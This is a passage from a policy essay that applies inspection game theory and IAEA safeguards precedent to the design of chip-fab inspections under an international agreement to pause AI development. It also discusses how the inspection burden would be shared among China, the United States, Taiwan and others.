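A weaker penalty raises all the required probabilities and brings them closer together. If the penalty falls from 100 to 10, the required probability is 91 percent for EUV machines and 80 percent for immersion scanners, so inspectors would have to watch both almost constantly. With a very large penalty, the required probability is close to V/C, and effort can be almost proportional to the gain. Grading therefore saves the most work when the penalty is severe.

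Deterrence depends on the penalty that a violator expects. If a state thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will punish it, a penalty of 100 deters it no more than a penalty of 10 that is sure to be imposed. Research on AI agreements is weak on this point. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and do not specify what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent.

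*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause AI development, each of which resumes if it catches the other cheating. In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from the race that follows detection. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if undetected and loses it 1.5 if detected, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The threat to resume is believable because a country that kept waiting while its rival advanced would get only 0.6, less than the 1.0 from racing.

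Gan warns that enough monitoring to deter cheating may not be enough to prevent it. A country that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting this to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, over three times the most that either country would pay for. A graded scheme designed only to deter would therefore protect poorly against a government that misjudged the odds.

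Some violators may not calculate the odds of being caught. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a large population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing well. This model might fit the owners of several hundred legacy fabs, who would hear if a competitor made forbidden chips and got away with it, though it describes two superpowers poorly. For fab owners, a few well-publicized penalties might matter more than the exact inspection rate.

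The monitoring needed in Gan's example also doubles over the first two years. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the country that is behind could catch up in under 6 months instead of 12 if it cheated, and its rival would have less time to respond. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost would delay that point to nearly 32 months. Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs, but they suggest that wasting inspectors could shorten an agreement.

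### Spreading inspectors out or sending them together

Suppose an inspectorate has enough staff to inspect one fab thoroughly or two lightly. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004), the better choice depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. Inspectors should divide their time between the two fabs if each extra day adds less to that chance than the day before, but spend it all at one fab, picked at random, if each extra day adds more.

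Checking exposure logs is more effective when spread across fabs. In the earlier example of a 28 nm fab, about 0.7 percent of the year's log entries were illicit. Checking 100 entries gives a 50 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 200 gives 75 percent. Suppose inspectors can check 200 entries in total and don't know which of two fabs is cheating. If they check 100 at each, they have a 50 percent chance of catching it. If they check all 200 at one fab, their chance is half of 75 percent, or about 38 percent.

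Concentrating effort may work better, however, in a search for a hidden production line, because a small team that searches half the buildings gives the operator time to move things into the other half. Suppose the line is in one of two fabs, and searching that fab has a 10 percent chance of finding it with 5 person-days and a 60 percent chance with 10. Splitting 10 person-days evenly between the fabs gives a 10 percent chance of finding the line, while spending them all at one fab chosen at random gives 30 percent. An inspectorate should therefore check some log entries from every site, but send full search teams to only a few sites chosen by lot.

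Avenhaus and Kilgour also found that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can be very inefficient. The IAEA's ceilings on person-days at each facility are a constraint of this kind, as is the illustrative rule that each visit to an immersion site takes 5 person-days. Negotiators could instead agree on a single budget for all immersion sites and let the inspectorate divide it. But a fab owner whose site was randomly selected for a 30-day search would probably want proof that the selection was fair.

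An operator can also count visits. A fab that had received all four of its annual visits by September would know that it wouldn't be inspected again until January. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies a game in which inspectors have a limited number of visits to use over a longer period, and the other side sees each one. If the inspectors commit to a suitable random schedule, the other side complies as long as any visits remain.

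To avoid this, the inspectorate could draw lots every month and give each immersion site a one in three chance of a visit, however recent the last one was. Each site would still get four visits a year on average, and with 100 sites the total workload would be fairly steady. However, a state needs about five months to turn wafers into accelerators, and a site would have a 13 percent chance of getting no visit in any given five months. A rule that no site may go more than four months unvisited would prevent such gaps, but an operator could then predict some of the visits.

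The inspectorate should keep the inspection dates secret but publish these probabilities, because a state that underestimated its chance of being caught might cheat even though the inspections were adequate. Game theorists use the term inspector leadership when the inspector announces a strategy and the other side responds to it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that inspectors announce their procedures in advance, and finds that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party then complies.

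### Sites where cheating is harder to see

Two immersion fabs may have the same scanners but differ in how easily inspectors could catch a violation. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) models a similar problem, in which police search warehouses for contraband. In the basic case, the police should visit each warehouse in inverse proportion to the chance that a visit would find contraband hidden there. Suppose a visit would catch a violation 60 percent of the time at a fab with sealed recorders on its scanners, and 20 percent of the time at one without. The fab without recorders should then get three quarters of the visits, which makes the overall chance of detection 15 percent at both. Because recorders would mean fewer visits, fab owners would have a good reason to accept them.

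The pattern changes when there is a lot to hide and there are few inspectors. In one of the paper's examples, three inspectors search six sites for seven hidden items. They do best if they always visit one site, never visit another and choose among the rest at random. The site they never visit is the one where they could expect to find the least, and the hider fills it. On average, the inspectors miss 5.6 of the seven items.

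Legacy fabs should still have some chance of inspection. Bahamondes and Dahan find that when the hider has little to hide, every site should have some chance of a visit, and a secret program to make 10,000 accelerators would need only a tiny part of the world's scanner capacity. Their model has no penalty for being caught. The hider always hides something, and the inspectors only try to limit what they miss, so the model is a better guide to finding a violation than to deterring one.

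At a fab, inspectors might detect the same illicit wafers through exposure logs, purchase records or a visit. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) extends the analysis to detectors whose coverage overlaps in this way, such as sensors on a gas network. If remote log checks had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation at an EUV site, visits would need only a 17 percent chance to bring the overall chance to 50 percent. This assumes that the two methods fail independently, but an operator who faked wafer identities might defeat both.

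### Should the country count as well as the machine?

The gain from cheating depends on the country as well as the machine. If the gain from misusing an immersion scanner is 40 in a country that makes its own high-bandwidth memory, it might be only 5 in one that would have to smuggle the memory in. With a penalty of 100, the required detection probability would fall from 29 percent to 5 percent.

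The IAEA already takes such differences into account in its State-level approaches, the inspection plans it writes for individual countries. *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, by the safeguards specialists Cooley and Moran, gives the example of a state that could build centrifuges to enrich uranium. The IAEA might then give more priority to detecting production or imports of the gas that centrifuges use.

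Inspection effort varies a lot between countries. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) gives the IAEA's person-days for 2015 by category of state. The table shows the averages when these are divided by the number of facilities. The states in the middle column have an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has concluded that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use.

| Facility | States with the protocol and the conclusion | States without the protocol |
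|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 7 person-days each | 28 |
| Enrichment plants | 113 | 155 |
| Conversion and fuel plants | 32 | 33 |

These averages are a rough guide, because the right-hand column covers only six reactors and the two groups may include different types of plant. The gap is wide for reactors but almost disappears for conversion and fuel plants, so the type of facility still matters a great deal even under tailored plans. Costs also vary by country. By 2013, safeguards in Iran cost about €12 million a year, more than in any other state, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015).

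The main objection to such differences is that they are discriminatory. When the IAEA's governing board discussed State-level approaches in September 2013, some member states raised questions and asked for more information. The IAEA held six technical meetings with its members and replied at length in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The document does not identify which states objected or what each wanted, but its assurances suggest they worried about political bias, new obligations and the use of information from other governments.

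The IAEA replied that its list of six factors was complete and excluded "political or other extraneous considerations". It said it would consult each state about the plan for that state, check outside information, and ask the state for clarification where appropriate. The aim was to make inspections more efficient within each state, "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another".

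This is a good answer to the charge of political bias, but it leaves room for judgment. Cooley and Moran considered scoring states on the factors and decided that the general characteristics behind them could not be meaningfully quantified. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) instead favors a formal, numerical method for dividing inspections among states, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally stressed objectivity. A numerical method would still require judgment to choose the values of V and C, but a state could at least see which value it disagreed with.

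Outsiders must also be able to check that states are treated fairly. FDD complains that the IAEA's annual report for 2015 gave no figures on whether inspectors had met their goals, although the report for 2000 had given them in detail. If a state gets four times as many inspection days as its neighbor and cannot see the results, it will find it hard to accept that the reasons are technical.

The IAEA promises equal treatment only to states with the same type of agreement, and the largest inequality is between types. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA inspects only facilities that it selects from a list they offer. An AI agreement could not copy this, because it most needs to cover the United States and China.

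A state already under sanctions has less to lose from new ones, so the deterrence formula requires a higher chance of catching it. If its penalty were 20 instead of 100, inspectors would need a 67 percent chance of catching the misuse of an immersion scanner, instead of 29 percent. The United States and its allies already keep EUV scanners from China, so they cannot threaten to take that access away. If the MATCH Act ended ASML's servicing in China, they could no longer threaten to withdraw that either. Following the formula strictly would mean inspecting China more because other countries had already punished it, and China would be unlikely to accept that.

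A workable compromise would be to let the level of inspection vary with technical capabilities, but to assume the same penalty for everyone and ignore suspected intentions. Poor cooperation could still lead to more visits. In Cooley and Moran's account of the IAEA, inspectors may have to do more work to reach the same objectives if a state is slow to answer questions or restricts access.

### Who would carry the burden

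Even a rule that never mentions countries would affect them differently. EUV scanners are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other allied states, while China makes its advanced chips with immersion scanners. Suppose China has none of the 30 EUV sites in the earlier illustrative scheme, 40 of the 100 immersion sites and 160 of the 400 legacy sites. Suppose also that ten of the immersion sites make advanced chips, eight of them in China. All these numbers are invented.

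| Which sites get intensive inspection | Person-days in China | Person-days elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV sites only | 816 | 4,824 | 14% |
| EUV sites and immersion sites that make advanced chips | 1,616 | 5,024 | 24% |
| All EUV and immersion sites | 4,816 | 10,824 | 31% |
| All sites | 24,000 | 39,600 | 38% |

No government appears to have taken a position on where to draw this line, so we can only infer their arguments from their interests. China would probably want intensive inspection only at EUV sites and argue that inspection effort should be proportional to output. By the weights used earlier, its DUV fleet could do the work of about 32 EUV scanners, while ASML counts 314 EUV scanners in use elsewhere. China therefore has less than a tenth of the combined capacity, even before counting other countries' immersion scanners. It could add that most of its immersion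 scanners make ordinary chips.

The United States would probably answer that secret output matters more than total output. It could point out that Huawei bought wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and that China's scanner makers publish almost nothing. It would also notice that limiting intensive inspection to EUV would send inspectors every month into the fabs of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which have the most valuable process secrets in the industry, but only every three months into SMIC's. It would therefore want intensive inspection for at least the immersion sites that make AI chips.

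They might be less keen to include all immersion sites. In the example, that would add 4,000 person-days in China but 6,000 elsewhere, many of them at fabs making chips for cars and industry in Europe, Japan and other places. Those fabs would have to accept monthly inspections because of a rivalry between two other countries, so their owners and governments would probably prefer a rule based on what each site makes.

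Taiwan has the most to lose if the line is drawn at EUV, and it might not have a seat at the negotiations, since most countries do not recognize it as a state. The IAEA faced a similar problem, but it has had a tailored inspection plan for what it calls "Taiwan, China" since January 2008, and lists it separately from the 53 states that had such plans by 2014. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but Taiwan would want firm guarantees that no inspector could pass TSMC's secrets to a competitor on the mainland.

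An uneven burden could also prevent an agreement altogether. In Gan's model, each country joins only if it gains more from the agreement than it pays for monitoring, so the less willing country determines whether there is an agreement. If monitoring cost one country twice as much as in Gan's main example, the model implies that country would refuse from the start, even if the other paid nothing. Those costs cover only resources, and although states could split the bill for inspectors however they liked, they could not split the risk to TSMC's secrets.

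The most likely compromise is probably intensive inspection of EUV sites and of any immersion site that makes advanced chips. This would add little work and give each side some of what it wants. But the two sides would then have to agree on which immersion sites make advanced chips, and they would disagree from the start about a plant like Hua Hong's Fab 6, which sells 28 nm chips while reportedly preparing to make 7 nm ones.
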